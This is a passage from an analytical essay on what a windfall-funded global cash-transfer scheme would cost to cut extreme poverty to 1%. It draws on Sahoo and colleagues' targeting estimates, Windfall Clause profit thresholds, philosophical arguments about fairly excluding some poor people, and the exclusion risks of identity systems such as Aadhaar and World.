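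In the 34 countries, missing information adds $159 billion a year to the cost of flexible payments. Only about 25 cents of each dollar closes the poverty gap. The other 75 cents goes to people who are not poor or raises poor people above the line. Much of it still helps, since someone living on $2.50 a day can use the money too. To check this, Sahoo and colleagues compared their payments with ones designed to raise the average logarithm of consumption, a measure that also counts gains above the poverty line. Their own payments did only about 1% worse on that measure.

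Missing information multiplied the cost by 5.5 in the earlier version and by 4.0 in the later one. The countries added in the later version probably explain much of the drop. They include Congo-Kinshasa, where 84% of people are extremely poor, so even a fund with no information about households would make most of its payments there to extremely poor people.

Using a single payment size adds 39% to the cost, which a fund might accept in exchange for a rule people can understand. The size of that payment then matters a great deal. A standard proxy means test did about as well as the purpose-built method when both used a well-chosen amount. But existing programmes tend to pay around a fifth of what a poor person consumes. Someone on $1.50 a day would get 30 cents and still be 35 cents short of the line. Payments that small cannot reduce the poverty rate very far, whatever the budget.

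Better information costs much less than it saves. A fund that knew only each household's region, and whether it was in a town or the countryside, would pay 45% more than one that used all the traits. In Togo, payments based on satellite images alone cost 18% more than payments based on household traits. Sending a questionnaire to every household there would cost an extra $16 million and save $272 million in payments. Larger research surveys might also pay for themselves. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that if 10% more data cut costs by a further 1%, the world would save around $3 billion a year for an outlay of tens of millions.

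### Malawi, India and Colombia

The case for targeting differs enormously between countries. These figures come from the December version:

| | Malawi | India | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2019 | 2022 | 2016 |
| Poverty rate in the survey | 70.1% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Yearly cost of reducing it to 1% | $4.3 billion | $17.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Cost as a share of GDP | 32% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
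| Cost as a share of government revenue | 220% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

In Malawi, paying everyone the same amount would cost little more than the best targeted scheme, because seven in ten people are poor and many of the rest are hard to distinguish from the poor. A fund could reasonably skip the household interviews there and avoid arguments about who qualifies. In India and Colombia, about 97% of a universal payment would go to people above the poverty line, and both gain more from targeting than any of the other 21 countries.

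Not knowing people's incomes also adds more to the cost, relative to the poverty gap, where poverty is rare. Across the 23 countries, flexible payments cost between 2.4 and 13.6 times the poverty gap, with Malawi at the bottom and Colombia and India near the top. In India, basing payments on traits costs far less than paying everyone, but a fund would still spend many dollars to close one dollar of the gap.

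Most of the countries with the worst ratios can afford their own schemes. The cost is no more than about 1.5% of GDP in Bangladesh, Colombia, India, Indonesia and South Africa, which together account for $45 billion of the $170 billion. If these five governments paid for their own schemes, a windfall fund would need about $125 billion for the other 18 countries. Nearly half of that would go to Nigeria and Ethiopia.

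Malawi could not afford the scheme, which would cost more than twice what its government collects in revenue. Across the 34 countries in the later version, the average cost is 16% of GDP. Sahoo and colleagues note that taxation in 18 countries took more than 90 years to rise by that share of GDP during the twentieth century.

### The cost worldwide

Sahoo and colleagues estimated the global cost from how the ratio of cost to poverty gap changes with a country's poverty rate. They used this relationship to project costs for countries without suitable surveys. Some countries have almost no extreme poverty, so the global rate reaches 1% once no country's rate is above 1.6%.

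The estimate has changed little as the sample has grown. In an October 2025 draft, Sahoo and colleagues covered 19 countries with 43% of the world's poor and estimated the global cost at $335 billion. Their estimate was $318 billion in December and is now $304 billion. All three figures are about 0.3% of GWP. This stability is reassuring, but about a quarter of the world's poor still live in countries where the cost is projected.

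The newer poverty line of $3.00 a day raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64%, to $347 billion. Sahoo and colleagues do not give a global figure for that line. If the cost rose by the same percentage everywhere, the global total would be about $500 billion, or nearly 0.5% of GWP.

Rich countries gave $223 billion in foreign aid in 2023 and have since cut it. The world spends about seven times the cost of the scheme on alcohol. Paul Niehaus, one of the economists behind the study and a co-founder of GiveDirectly, tells people who ask how much to donate to give 0.3% of their income. Levitt (2026), in *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost*, calculates that this is $135 a year for an American who earns $45,000. But 0.3% is enough only if everyone in the world gives it, including the poor. If only the OECD's mostly rich member countries paid, they would need to give 0.47% of their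 output.

Levitt also compares the $318 billion with the $895 billion cost of a universal basic income. The comparison understates how much targeting saves, because the $895 billion covers everyone in just 23 countries, while the $318 billion is for the whole world.

### How much profit one firm would need

Under the illustrative rates that O’Keefe and colleagues suggest for the Windfall Clause, one firm could pay for a scheme that costs *s* percent of GWP if its profit, also as a percentage of GWP, were:

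*p* = 1 + (*s* − 0.009) / 0.2

For the global estimate of 0.28%, *p* is about 2.4. The December estimate of 0.3% gives about 2.5.

| What the payments would cover | Yearly cost | Share of GWP | Profit needed by one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world, with perfect information | $86 billion | 0.08% | 1.4% of GWP ($1.5 trillion) |
| The whole world, with flexible payments | $304 billion | 0.28% | 2.4% ($2.5 trillion) |
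| 34 countries at the $3.00 line, with flexible payments | $347 billion | 0.32% | 2.6% ($2.8 trillion) |
| Everyone in 23 countries, $2.15 a day | $895 billion | 0.84% | 5.1% ($5.5 trillion) |
| Everyone in 34 countries, $2.15 a day | $1.1 trillion | 1.0% | 6.1% ($6.6 trillion) |

Missing information makes the global scheme about three and a half times as expensive, but the firm's profit has to be only 1.75 times as large. This is because the clause collects very little until profit passes 1% of GWP, and profit has to pass that level in either case. The top row is the least certain. The October draft cited other estimates of the poverty gap, from 0.11% to 0.17% of GWP, which would require a profit of 1.5% to 1.8% of GWP.

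No firm earns close to any of these profits. In 2018 the most profitable technology company, Apple, earned about 0.06% of GWP. At its latest quarterly rate, NVIDIA would earn $310 billion a year. It would have to earn about eight times as much to cover the whole $304 billion.

The calculation also assumes that a single firm earns the windfall. Two equal firms would need combined profits of 3.3% of GWP. The distributor would have to spend all of the money on ending extreme poverty. If it divided $304 billion equally among everyone alive, each person would get about $37 a year. The average extremely poor person is roughly $120 a year below the line, so most would stay below it.

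A fund that owned assets could provide the same income without waiting for a windfall. If it spent 5% of its value each year, it would need about $6 trillion. Senator Sanders's proposed American fund would be larger than that, and its yearly payout of $350 billion would cover the global scheme if the money went abroad. Existing pledges are much smaller, but they could still help a single country substantially. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away roughly $120 billion, and spending 5% of that each year would provide $6 billion, which is more than the estimated cost for Malawi.

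### Old surveys and missing people

The cost for each country is for the year of its survey, and some of the surveys are old. South Africa's survey in the December version is from 2010. Yemen's is from 2014, when 19.8% of people were extremely poor. An estimate for 2023, after years of war, puts the rate at 69.1%, so the study's $6.1 billion for Yemen is surely far too low. Outdated surveys can also make costs too high. Ethiopia's rate was 35.6% in its 2021 survey but only 15.0% in the estimate for 2023. This problem affects the global figure less because it uses poverty estimates for 2023.

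Sahoo and colleagues also assume that the fund always has fresh data, since they match each household's traits with its consumption at the same moment. A real scheme would often rely on older interviews and would have to spend more to reach the same poverty rate.

Household surveys tend to miss refugees, displaced people and people without citizenship, especially those in camps. Sahoo and colleagues set an upper limit on the added cost by assuming a fund paid the full $2.15 a day to every refugee and displaced person the UN counts. That would raise the global cost from 0.28% to 0.32% of GWP, and the profit one firm would need from 2.4% to about 2.6%. Sahoo and colleagues do not make a similar adjustment for people who are poor within better-off households.

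Two further assumptions in the study probably matter more. The first is that the money adds to existing aid and welfare programmes, so a government that cut its own payments when the fund arrived would undo part of the effect. The second is that a dollar given to a household raises what it can consume by exactly a dollar, with no change in prices, wages or exchange rates.

### The last one percent

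The estimate is much lower because the target is 1% rather than zero. About 13% of people in the 34 countries were extremely poor when the surveys took place. Reducing that share to 1% would cost $211 billion a year. Reducing it to zero would cost $1.1 trillion a year, because it would in effect require paying everyone the full poverty line. The last percentage point would therefore cost about $900 billion, more than four times as much as the first twelve.

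To leave nobody poor, the fund's payment formula has to give everyone with the same observable traits as much as the poorest of them needs. Most families with brick walls and a refrigerator are comfortable, but at least one has lost its income and has almost nothing to eat. Since the fund cannot tell which family that is, it has to pay all of them as if they had nothing.

For the same reason, the first dollars are the most effective. In Togo, schemes with modest poverty-reduction targets spent at least 80% of their money on closing the gap, because they could concentrate on the people who were most obviously poor. A windfall much smaller than $304 billion would still do a lot of good, and more per dollar than the full programme.

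A global poverty rate of 1% would leave about 80 million people in extreme poverty. Some would get no payment because their homes look too comfortable to qualify. The others would be the poorest people in each group that does get paid, because payments based on their neighbours' needs would be too small for them.

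## Whether it is fair to miss some of the poor

A fund that failed to pay some poor people could defend itself by saying that it helped far more people than it missed. Whether that is a good enough answer to the people it missed depends on how much one person's misfortune should count and whether those people ever had a chance of being paid.

### Judging a scheme by the worst-off individual

At its strictest, the difference principle looks only at the level of the worst-off individual. Suppose ten people live on $1.00 a day and everyone else has more than $2.00. A targeted scheme gives $1.00 a day to each of the ten that it finds, but has a 20% chance of missing each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of missing none of them is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. The other 89% of the time, at least one person still lives on $1.00, so under the strict rule the scheme is no improvement,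 even though consumption doubled for the people it reached.

The same fund could instead pay everyone 20 cents:

| | Targeted payment | Universal payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to each of the ten, if it arrives | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Average level of the ten afterwards | $1.80 | $1.20 |
| Level of the worst-off person, on average | $1.11 | $1.20 |

The strict rule prefers the universal payment, although it leaves the ten with 60 cents a day less on average.

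Better data would hardly help a large scheme pass this test. Even if a scheme had only a 1% chance of missing each of 1,000 destitute people, its chance of missing none would be about 1 in 23,000. Universal schemes would fail too, since they also miss a few people. Because the test gives almost no credit to any real scheme, it is not much use for choosing between them.

The strict rule also favors schemes whose mistakes are shared, which is odd. If all ten people live in the same kind of house, a formula may find all of them or miss all of them. The chance of missing none is then 80%, compared with 11% if the mistakes were independent. But the scheme still misses two people on average, and it has a 20% chance of missing all ten.

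### Judging a scheme by a group's prospects

Rawls avoids most of this problem because he treats the least advantaged as a group and judges their position by the life a representative member can expect. If the ten are landless labourers, a representative labourer can expect $1.80 a day under the targeted scheme and $1.20 under the universal one, so targeting is better by his standard.

The result now depends on who belongs to the group. Suppose the scheme always reaches eight of the ten, who live in thatched huts, but never reaches the other two, who are widows living in a relative's brick house. It still misses 20% of the ten, and their average is still $1.80, but the widows can expect only $1.00. Rawls accepts that any way of picking out the least advantaged is "bound to be somewhat ad hoc". He treats sex or race as marking a separate position when people's basic rights depend on it. A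 cash payment is not a basic right in his sense, but a fund that took his approach seriously would still have a reason to check how its formula treats widows, not only the poor on average.

If one of the widows asked why she got nothing, the fund could say that its scheme gave destitute people better prospects than any other it could afford. That is a real reason, but it may not satisfy her, and Rawls did not design his principles to settle individual cases like hers.

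He writes that it is an even greater injustice when officials break their own rules and people who are already disadvantaged suffer arbitrary treatment in cases where the rules would have protected them. If a clerk lost the widow's form, or an enumerator recorded a refrigerator she doesn't own, the fund has wronged her by its own standards and should pay her. Although she is just as hungry if everyone followed the rules and the formula was wrong about her, she can't make that complaint.

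### Comparing the complaints of two poor people

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in a view called contractualism, asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. In the version he first defended, people can object only on their own behalf, so a small gain to each of a million people does not add up to one very large reason. An objection is stronger the worse off the person would be and the more the alternative would help them.

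In the earlier example of 100 people, 30 are poor and have 100 each. The fund can either pay everyone 30 or pay 100 each to 30 people, 20 of whom are poor.

| | After universal payment | After targeted payment | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person the test finds | 130 | 200 | Loses 70 if the fund pays everyone |
| Poor person the test misses | 130 | 100 | Loses 30 if the fund targets |

A poor person whom the test finds has more to lose from universal payment than a person it misses has to lose from targeting, but the missed person ends up poorer. Under the welfare formula from Hanna and Olken's study, the found person's complaint against universal payment is stronger if inequality aversion (*ρ*) is below about 2.5, and the missed person's complaint against targeting is stronger if it is higher. At a *ρ* of 3, adding up everyone's welfare still favours targeting, because the test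 finds twice as many poor people as it misses, but comparing one person's complaint with another's favours universal payment.

It seems wrong to ignore the numbers completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism discusses a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers on one rock or one on another. Each of the six has the same complaint about drowning, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. One reply is that if a coin toss is right when there is one person on each rock, using it for five against one treats the other four as if they weren't there. When complaints are about equally strong, a fund could likewise choose the scheme that satisfies more of them.

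Derek Parfit gave an example that makes ignoring the numbers look even worse. Everyone will die at 30 unless someone helps. A treatment could give one woman 40 more years, or it could give five more years to her and to each of a million others. If people's complaints can't be combined, she gets the 40 years because hers is the strongest. A fund that followed this reasoning might give its whole budget to one poor person. Parfit thought it was clearly false that the woman should get the 40 years, and proposed letting people appeal to the good of others too. Defenders of Scanlon's original view reply that this change gives up what made the view different from adding up welfare.

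### Before and after the test

The strength of the missed person's complaint also depends on whether it is judged before or after the test. Before the test, each poor person in the example has a two in three chance of receiving 100, worth 67 on average, compared with a guaranteed 30 under the universal scheme. Many would sensibly take the chance. After the test, ten of them receive nothing. In 1998 Scanlon held that a principle must be acceptable to people who know how things turned out for them. He and most other contractualists now give at least some weight to people's prospects beforehand.

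This defence of targeting works only if the people it misses really had a chance, and the widow in the brick house didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which Jeb, an Amish farmer, gets nothing from air travel but is killed by debris falling from a plane. One answer is that Jeb gains from a broader principle that lets everyone, including him, live as they choose at some small risk to others. The widow would need a comparable benefit. A fund could offer her one only if it paid something outside its formula, such as a small pension for every old person.

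Learning about a particular mistake can change what the fund should do. Frances Kamm compares two rules for ambulances. One lets them speed to hospital when this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. The other forbids a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the first rule and reject the second. Similarly, a fund might reasonably adopt a test that it knows will miss some people, but it is harder to justify turning away a widow after a nurse reports that she is starving.

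*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* supports giving priority to people who definitely exist over those who may turn out not to. The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that judging by people's prospects can give far too much priority to identified people. A fund faces this danger in practice because the people whose cases reach it tend to have a nurse, a priest or a literate nephew to speak for them. Every payment to them uses money that could have gone to people nobody has reported. A fund can set aside part of its budget for such cases, but they shouldn't dominate its spending.

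### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Two schemes can have the same exclusion error but treat people very differently over time. Suppose 1,000 households are equally poor and a fund can pay 800 of them each year. If the fund draws lots every year, each household has a 20% chance of missing out each year, and after three years about eight households will have received nothing. If it uses a fixed formula that excludes the same kind of house every year, 200 households will have received nothing after three years.

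Utilitarians have trouble explaining why even a single draw might be fairer than simply choosing someone. If two people need the same thing equally, tossing a coin for it produces the same expected welfare as giving it to the first person. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case like this against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. He thought the coin was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

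John Broome explains this with the idea of a claim, which is a reason why a particular person is owed something. Two patients who equally need the same kidney have equal claims to it. Giving it to one outright overrides the other's claim, while a lottery partly satisfies that claim by giving the other patient a chance. Broome thinks people with slightly weaker claims should have a slightly smaller chance instead of none, so he favours lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim.

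Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply Broome's view to predictions in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They worry most about people rejected by one decision-maker after another, which can happen when many organisations buy the same software. It could also happen if several charities used one government's poverty registry. A household that the registry wrongly scored as too well off would miss every payment, whereas it would have several chances if each charity assessed it separately.

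Enumerators' carelessness is not a substitute for a lottery. They make some mistakes more or less at random, but they may also be more careless with people they look down on. For this reason, Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a way to give people fair chances. Even a single random mistake can do harm if it stays in a registry for eight years.

### Drawing lots among people who may be poor

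A formula might predict that one household consumes $2.49 a day per person and another $2.51. If the cutoff is $2.50, only the first gets money, even though the predictions could easily be wrong by 50 cents. A lottery seems fairer here, because the fund doesn't know which household is poorer.

The fund can limit the lottery to doubtful cases. Suppose there are 1,000 households and money for 250. The fund could pay the 125 with the lowest predicted consumption, then draw lots among the next 250 for the other 125 payments. Jain and colleagues tested this method on 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, using predictions of who would be out of work for at least a year. When they chose the quarter with the highest predicted risk, they were right about 63% of the time. Drawing lots for half of the places lowered that rate by only 0.8%, because people just above and below the cutoff had nearly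 the same risk.

They also tried a more direct way to find the doubtful cases, training 11 models on different halves of the data. They gave a place to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter, and filled the remaining places by a draw that gave people better chances if more of the models had chosen them. When the models were random forests, the draw decided 32% of the places, and accuracy fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. The models predicted unemployment rather than poverty, so a fund would have to check that the loss was as small with its own data.

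Neither method helps a poor person whom every model wrongly classes as not poor with high confidence. The widow in the brick house, for example, would never enter the draw. Jain and colleagues suggest a separate lottery for people unlike most of those in the training data, since predictions about them are less reliable. In their test, only 1% to 3% of the places went into this lottery, so it would help few people unless a fund set aside more.

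Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries because someone with a very weak claim can win. If one person will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger, it would be very unfair for the second to win the medicine in a draw. Restricting the lottery to people with similar claims mostly answers this objection. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood also reject weighted lotteries, but Sharadin argues in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that their objection fails. It is hard to work out how strong each claim is, but a ranking has the same problem, and its exact scores make the problem harder to see.

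A more serious objection for a cash fund is that money can be divided, while Broome's argument is about kidneys and other things that people can't share. If 300 households might be poor and the fund has $30,000, it can give each household $100 instead of drawing lots for 100 payments of $300. Splitting the money is usually fairer, and also better in the view of anyone who gives priority to the worst-off. A lottery makes more sense when a small payment would achieve little, for example when a household needs a roof that costs $300, or when the fund plans to repeat the draw, so that the losers get another chance.

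### Shame and respect

Some philosophers object to making people prove they are badly off, even if the test is accurate. Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, imagines someone who can't find work when jobs are plentiful. To get help, he has to admit to himself that nobody wants what he can do, and then convince officials of it. Wolff thought this would be humiliating even in an ideal society, and preferred unconditional benefits, although they might be less fair in other ways. Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar point by imagining letters from the state telling people they are getting extra money because their talents are worth so little.

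Firth (2013) replies in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* that people feel shame only when they believe they lack something on which their worth depends. Nobody in an ideal egalitarian society would think a person's worth depends on marketable talent, so revealing a lack of it would not be shameful. This is a good reply to Wolff's claim about an ideal society, which is all that Firth set out to refute, but someone whose neighbours do think less of the poor could still feel shame. Wolff also pointed out that constantly having to justify a claim can make people feel distrusted, and that officials are often rude to claimants. In a later article, he considered gentler tests, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling.

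A proxy means test is probably less humiliating than Wolff's example, because nobody has to explain why they failed to find work. Being on the resulting list would hardly set anyone apart in Malawi, where most people are poor, but it might in Colombia, where extreme poverty is rare.

Poverty itself can also cause shame. Scanlon's essay *The Diversity of Objections to Inequality* points out that when some people's way of life sets the standard for a society, those with much less may be ashamed of how they live. A universal payment spares a mother the shame of applying, but if it is too small to buy her children shoes, they may still be ashamed of going to school barefoot.

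### Secret formulas

A fund that keeps its formula secret makes cheating harder, but people it rejects can't tell whether it made a mistake. Contractualists have considered a similar question about moving toxic waste. City officials can warn residents beforehand, knowing that a few will ignore the warning and come to look, or they can tell no one, which would injure fewer people. Most contractualists think the officials should give the warning, partly because everyone has an interest in officials not hiding important information for fear that the public will misuse it.

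This is a reason against secrecy, though a weaker one than in the waste case, because a household that games a formula takes money from someone poorer, while a person who misuses a warning mostly hurts herself. A fund could keep the exact weights secret but tell each household which facts it has recorded, so that a family can object if the record lists a refrigerator they don't own. This would catch clerical errors, but it wouldn't help someone whose poverty doesn't show in an accurate record.

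Drawing lots near the cutoff would make it safer to publish more about how households are chosen, because hiding a radio only slightly improves a household's chances in a weighted draw. With a strict cutoff, a household at $2.51 can gain the entire payment by hiding one.

### Leaving out ethnicity and caste

Leaving ethnicity and caste out of a formula, as Sahoo and colleagues did, avoids an obvious kind of discrimination, but it can make the formula worse at finding poor people from groups that have suffered discrimination.

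Suppose 200 families live under tin roofs, 100 from an ethnic majority and 100 from a minority. Ten of the majority families are poor, and so are 30 of the minority families. The fund pays everyone in any category where at least a quarter of families are poor. If it ignores ethnicity, it pays none of the 200 families, because only 20% of them are poor. If it uses ethnicity, it pays only the 100 minority families. It could also make 100 payments by drawing lots among all 200.

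| | Payments | Poor majority families missed, out of 10 | Poor minority families missed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring ethnicity | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Using ethnicity | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Drawing lots among all 200 | 100 | 5 on average | 15 on average |

Using ethnicity to choose recipients reaches the most poor families. But a poor family from the ethnic majority gets nothing while a comfortable minority family in an identical house next door gets paid, and the fund could give no reason except their ethnicity. Rawls accepts inequalities based on fixed traits only if they benefit the people they disfavour and are acceptable from those people's point of view. It is hard to see how the ten poor majority families could accept this one.

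The fund would also have to keep a register of who belongs to which group, which could be dangerous if a hostile government got hold of it. These seem good enough reasons to leave ethnicity out of most formulas, even though the lottery in this example misses ten more poor families than the formula that uses ethnicity. A fund could reach some of those families by using other facts that are associated with discrimination, such as distance from a school or a lack of land.

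### What communities accept

People who live with these schemes do not always prefer the most accurate one. In the Indonesian experiment by Alatas and colleagues, residents complained less about the community meetings than about the slightly more accurate proxy means test, and were more satisfied with the resulting lists. This is a little surprising, since residents at the meetings ranked families aloud in front of their neighbours. Perhaps people mind a public judgement less when they help make it and can see how their neighbours reached it.

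That experiment compared ways of choosing the poor, so it does not show whether villagers would rather pay everyone. Iran's switch to equal payments is some evidence that people may prefer equal payments when they distrust the classification. But some of the Iranians who objected to the income groups would have lost money under them, and may have cared more about that than about fairness to the poor.

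Voters may also care more about payments to ineligible families than about poor families who are missed, as they did in Brazil. A fund that relied on popularity might therefore put too much effort into removing people from its lists. The people a scheme misses are often few and have little influence, so it can be popular even if it is hard to justify to them.

### The people a universal payment leaves in poverty

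The best reply in defense of targeting is that universal payments fail poor people too, but less visibly. In the example of 100 people, suppose the poverty line is 150. The targeted scheme lifts 20 of the 30 poor people above the line and leaves ten at 100. The universal scheme has no exclusion error, but it leaves all 30 poor, at 130. The 20 whom targeting would have lifted out of poverty are unlikely to complain, because without a test nobody knows who they are.

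*Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, in Broome's view, people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if it is very little or nothing. A fund could therefore be perfectly fair to the poor by giving each of them a cent. Broome can still say that such a fund does too little good, so its trustees would have to weigh fairness against how much the money helps.

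The reply is strongest when the budget is small. If the fund had 5,000 instead of 3,000, it could pay everyone 50, which would bring all 30 poor people up to the line. A test that left some of them with nothing would then be much harder to justify.

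## Delivering payments and checking who was left out

A fund that pays everyone doesn't need to identify who is poor, but it has to pay each living person exactly once. A fund that pays only some districts also has to check that claimants live there.

Fingerprint and iris systems do this in two steps. When someone registers, a computer compares their scan with those of everyone already on the list, and at each payment it compares a new scan only with that person's own record.

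Registration gets harder as the list grows. A list of 100 million people contains about 5 quadrillion pairs, so a system that confused only one pair in a trillion would still make about 5,000 false matches. Payment checks fail for reasons such as worn fingertips or a bad connection. If 2% of them failed each month, 2 million of the 100 million people would go unpaid that month. If the failures were random, about a fifth of recipients would miss at least one payment a year, but if the check failed for the same people every month, those 2 million would never be paid.

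### Civil registers

Governments traditionally use a civil register of births and deaths to establish who exists. According to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from just over a billion in 2017. More than half of them are children whose births were never registered. In most regions nearly all adults have an identity document, but in Sub-Saharan Africa only about 80% do, and in nine countries there fewer than 70% do. In Niger, the shares of men and women with a document differ by about 20 percentage points.

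A universal scheme in one of those nine countries would exclude more than 30% of adults if it required an official document. That is similar to the 37% of poor households that the proxy means test in Togo missed, but the fund would also bear the full cost of a universal scheme. Registers can also miss deaths, since a family gains little by reporting one and may lose a payment.

The fund could instead register people itself. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studies a Kenyan programme in which GiveDirectly's staff took a census of each village and confirmed households' eligibility on two more visits. The average village had 100 households, few enough for neighbours to know who lives there. This method wouldn't catch someone who registers in two villages, though staff could make that harder by registering neighbouring villages on the same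 day.

### Fingerprint checks in India

India has issued Aadhaar numbers to more than a billion people. Each number is linked to the holder's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, and many welfare programmes use it to check who is collecting a benefit.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) studied the introduction of Aadhaar identity checks in shops that distribute subsidised grain in the state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce theft of grain, and households without a linked Aadhaar number lost part of their ration. Theft fell later, when the state used the shops' electronic records to cut deliveries to shops that should have had grain left over. But many shops no longer had that grain, so their customers also received less. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during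 the reforms.

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, objected to the researchers' summary of their own findings. They called the outcome "pain without gain" and thought this was true despite the short period of reduced deliveries. The concern is even stronger for a cash fund that pays people directly, because middlemen have less to steal. Strict checks would probably save less money while excluding just as many people.

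Biometric checks can work well. In Andhra Pradesh, the same researchers found that biometric payments reached workers and pensioners faster and less money went missing, without people losing access. After more than a decade of such research, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar advise programmes to keep an offline fallback and to use the technology mainly to improve service rather than to save money.

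People can go without aid when a digital identity check fails and they have no fallback. The Rainforest Journalism Fund published the case of a pensioner in Rajasthan who has to prove digitally every year that she is alive. Her fingers are too bent for the scanner, she has no linked phone to receive a code, and face recognition was not working when she tried it. A postman used to bring pensioners their money and take a thumbprint on paper as proof of life. In The Wire's *Digital Exclusion*, a Jharkhand shopkeeper described old people who walk miles through the forest and leave without grain, even after he cleans their fingers and tries each one.

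Mismatched records can exclude people before they reach a scanner. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports that officials cancelled about 30 million ration cards for this reason. The mismatch was often due to a different spelling or an old address, but officials treated it as evidence of fraud.

Such mistakes can appear as savings in a government's accounts. Suppose a pension list contains 1,000 living people and 30 false names, each drawing $100 a year. A new identity check removes 25 of the false names and 40 of the living pensioners. The government records a saving of $6,500 a year, of which $4,000 came from people entitled to the money.

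### World and private proof of personhood

A private company could check identity without government help. The best-known attempt is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. It scans people's irises with a metal ball called an orb, checks that they have not registered before, and gives them a digital "World ID". Its founders once promoted it as a possible basis for a universal income.

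About 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, about 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Even if every user were extremely poor, they would make up only about 2% of the world's extremely poor people. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that World's new plan concentrates on business security in rich countries (the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea), and does not mention a basic income.

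Regulators have stopped it in several countries:

- **Spain:** World suspended its relaunch in February 2026 after a warning from the data protection agency, El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026) reported. About 400,000 people there had already had their irises scanned when the agency first stopped it in 2024. Some complaints concerned data from minors.
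- **Colombia:** The regulator made its closure order final in June 2026 and told World to delete its iris codes, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*.
- **Kenya:** World has deleted its Kenyan biometric data on the regulator's orders, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*.

Kenya's decision matters most for a windfall fund. The regulator held that people had not given their data voluntarily, because World paid them in cryptocurrency for registering. A fund that offered a destitute person several months' income for an iris scan would face the same objection. The fund could answer that objection only by offering an equally easy way to register without a scan.

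An iris scan also doesn't show where people live or whether they still control their accounts. Hustlers have exploited homeless people to game World's scanning stations, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*. The fund would need some local check even if it used iris scans.

| | Civil register | Aadhaar | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa | More than a billion people, in one country | 17.9 million people worldwide |
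| Children | Yes, if someone registers the birth | Yes | No, adults only |
| Main risk for a universal payment | People with no documents | Failed scans and mismatched records | Low coverage and legal bans |

In the poorest districts, a village census with photographs seems the best starting point. Official documents and fingerprints can help catch duplicates, as long as people without them still get paid.

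### Children, refugees and people without phones

The fund has to decide whether to pay households or individuals. GiveDirectly's long-running basic income trial in Kenya pays every adult. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, explain that paying the household might force some adults to stay in the household to keep benefiting. With individual payments, a woman who leaves a violent husband would keep her payment. Individual payments would also reach a widow who has no income but lives in a relative's comfortable house.

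Paying only adults leaves large families with less per person. If two adults receive $22.50 a month each, a couple without children has $22.50 per person, but a couple with four children has $7.50. A smaller payment for each child would narrow the gap, but parents could then gain by inventing children, and documents are a poor safeguard because many children have none. UNICEF (2024) counted 150 million children under five whose births were not registered, and at least 50 million more who were registered but had no birth certificate. A nurse or midwife could confirm that a child exists. The fund could hold part of each child's money in trust, as the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians does, but a hungry child needs most of it now.

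Refugees often lack papers from the country where they live, and some have good reason to avoid the authorities of the country they left. A fund that pays by residence could accept a camp's registration or make its own list. It should keep this list from both governments, since a record of names and locations could help someone find the refugees. A fund that required citizenship would exclude them, as Iran excluded Afghans.

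Mobile money is convenient, but it can exclude people who lack identification. About 41% of adults without identification say they cannot buy a SIM card, according to the World Bank. In the programme that Egger and colleagues studied, people without a phone could buy one from GiveDirectly and have the price deducted from their payment. This works for a payment of $1,000, but a phone would use up most of a payment of $30. The fund would also need to offer cash through a post office or shop, and let a frail person name someone to collect it.

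### What registration and delivery cost

Running such a scheme costs little compared with the payments. Sahoo and colleagues report that governments typically spend $1 to $3 per household on a registration campaign. Malawi's cost $1.74 and Pakistan's $2.30 to $2.70. Delivery fees are usually about 1% to 3% of the amount delivered, though some governments pay a small flat fee instead. Pakistan pays 3%, and the Philippines negotiated a fee below 1%.

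The earlier division of $6 billion among three countries gave $4 billion to Country C, where half of the people are poor, and $1.8 billion to Country B, where 6% are. With five people to a household, the costs would be:

| | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 30 million | 8 million |
| Registration | $30–90 million | $8–24 million |
| Delivery | $18–54 million | $40–120 million |
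| Highest total, as a share of the payments | 8% | 3.6% |

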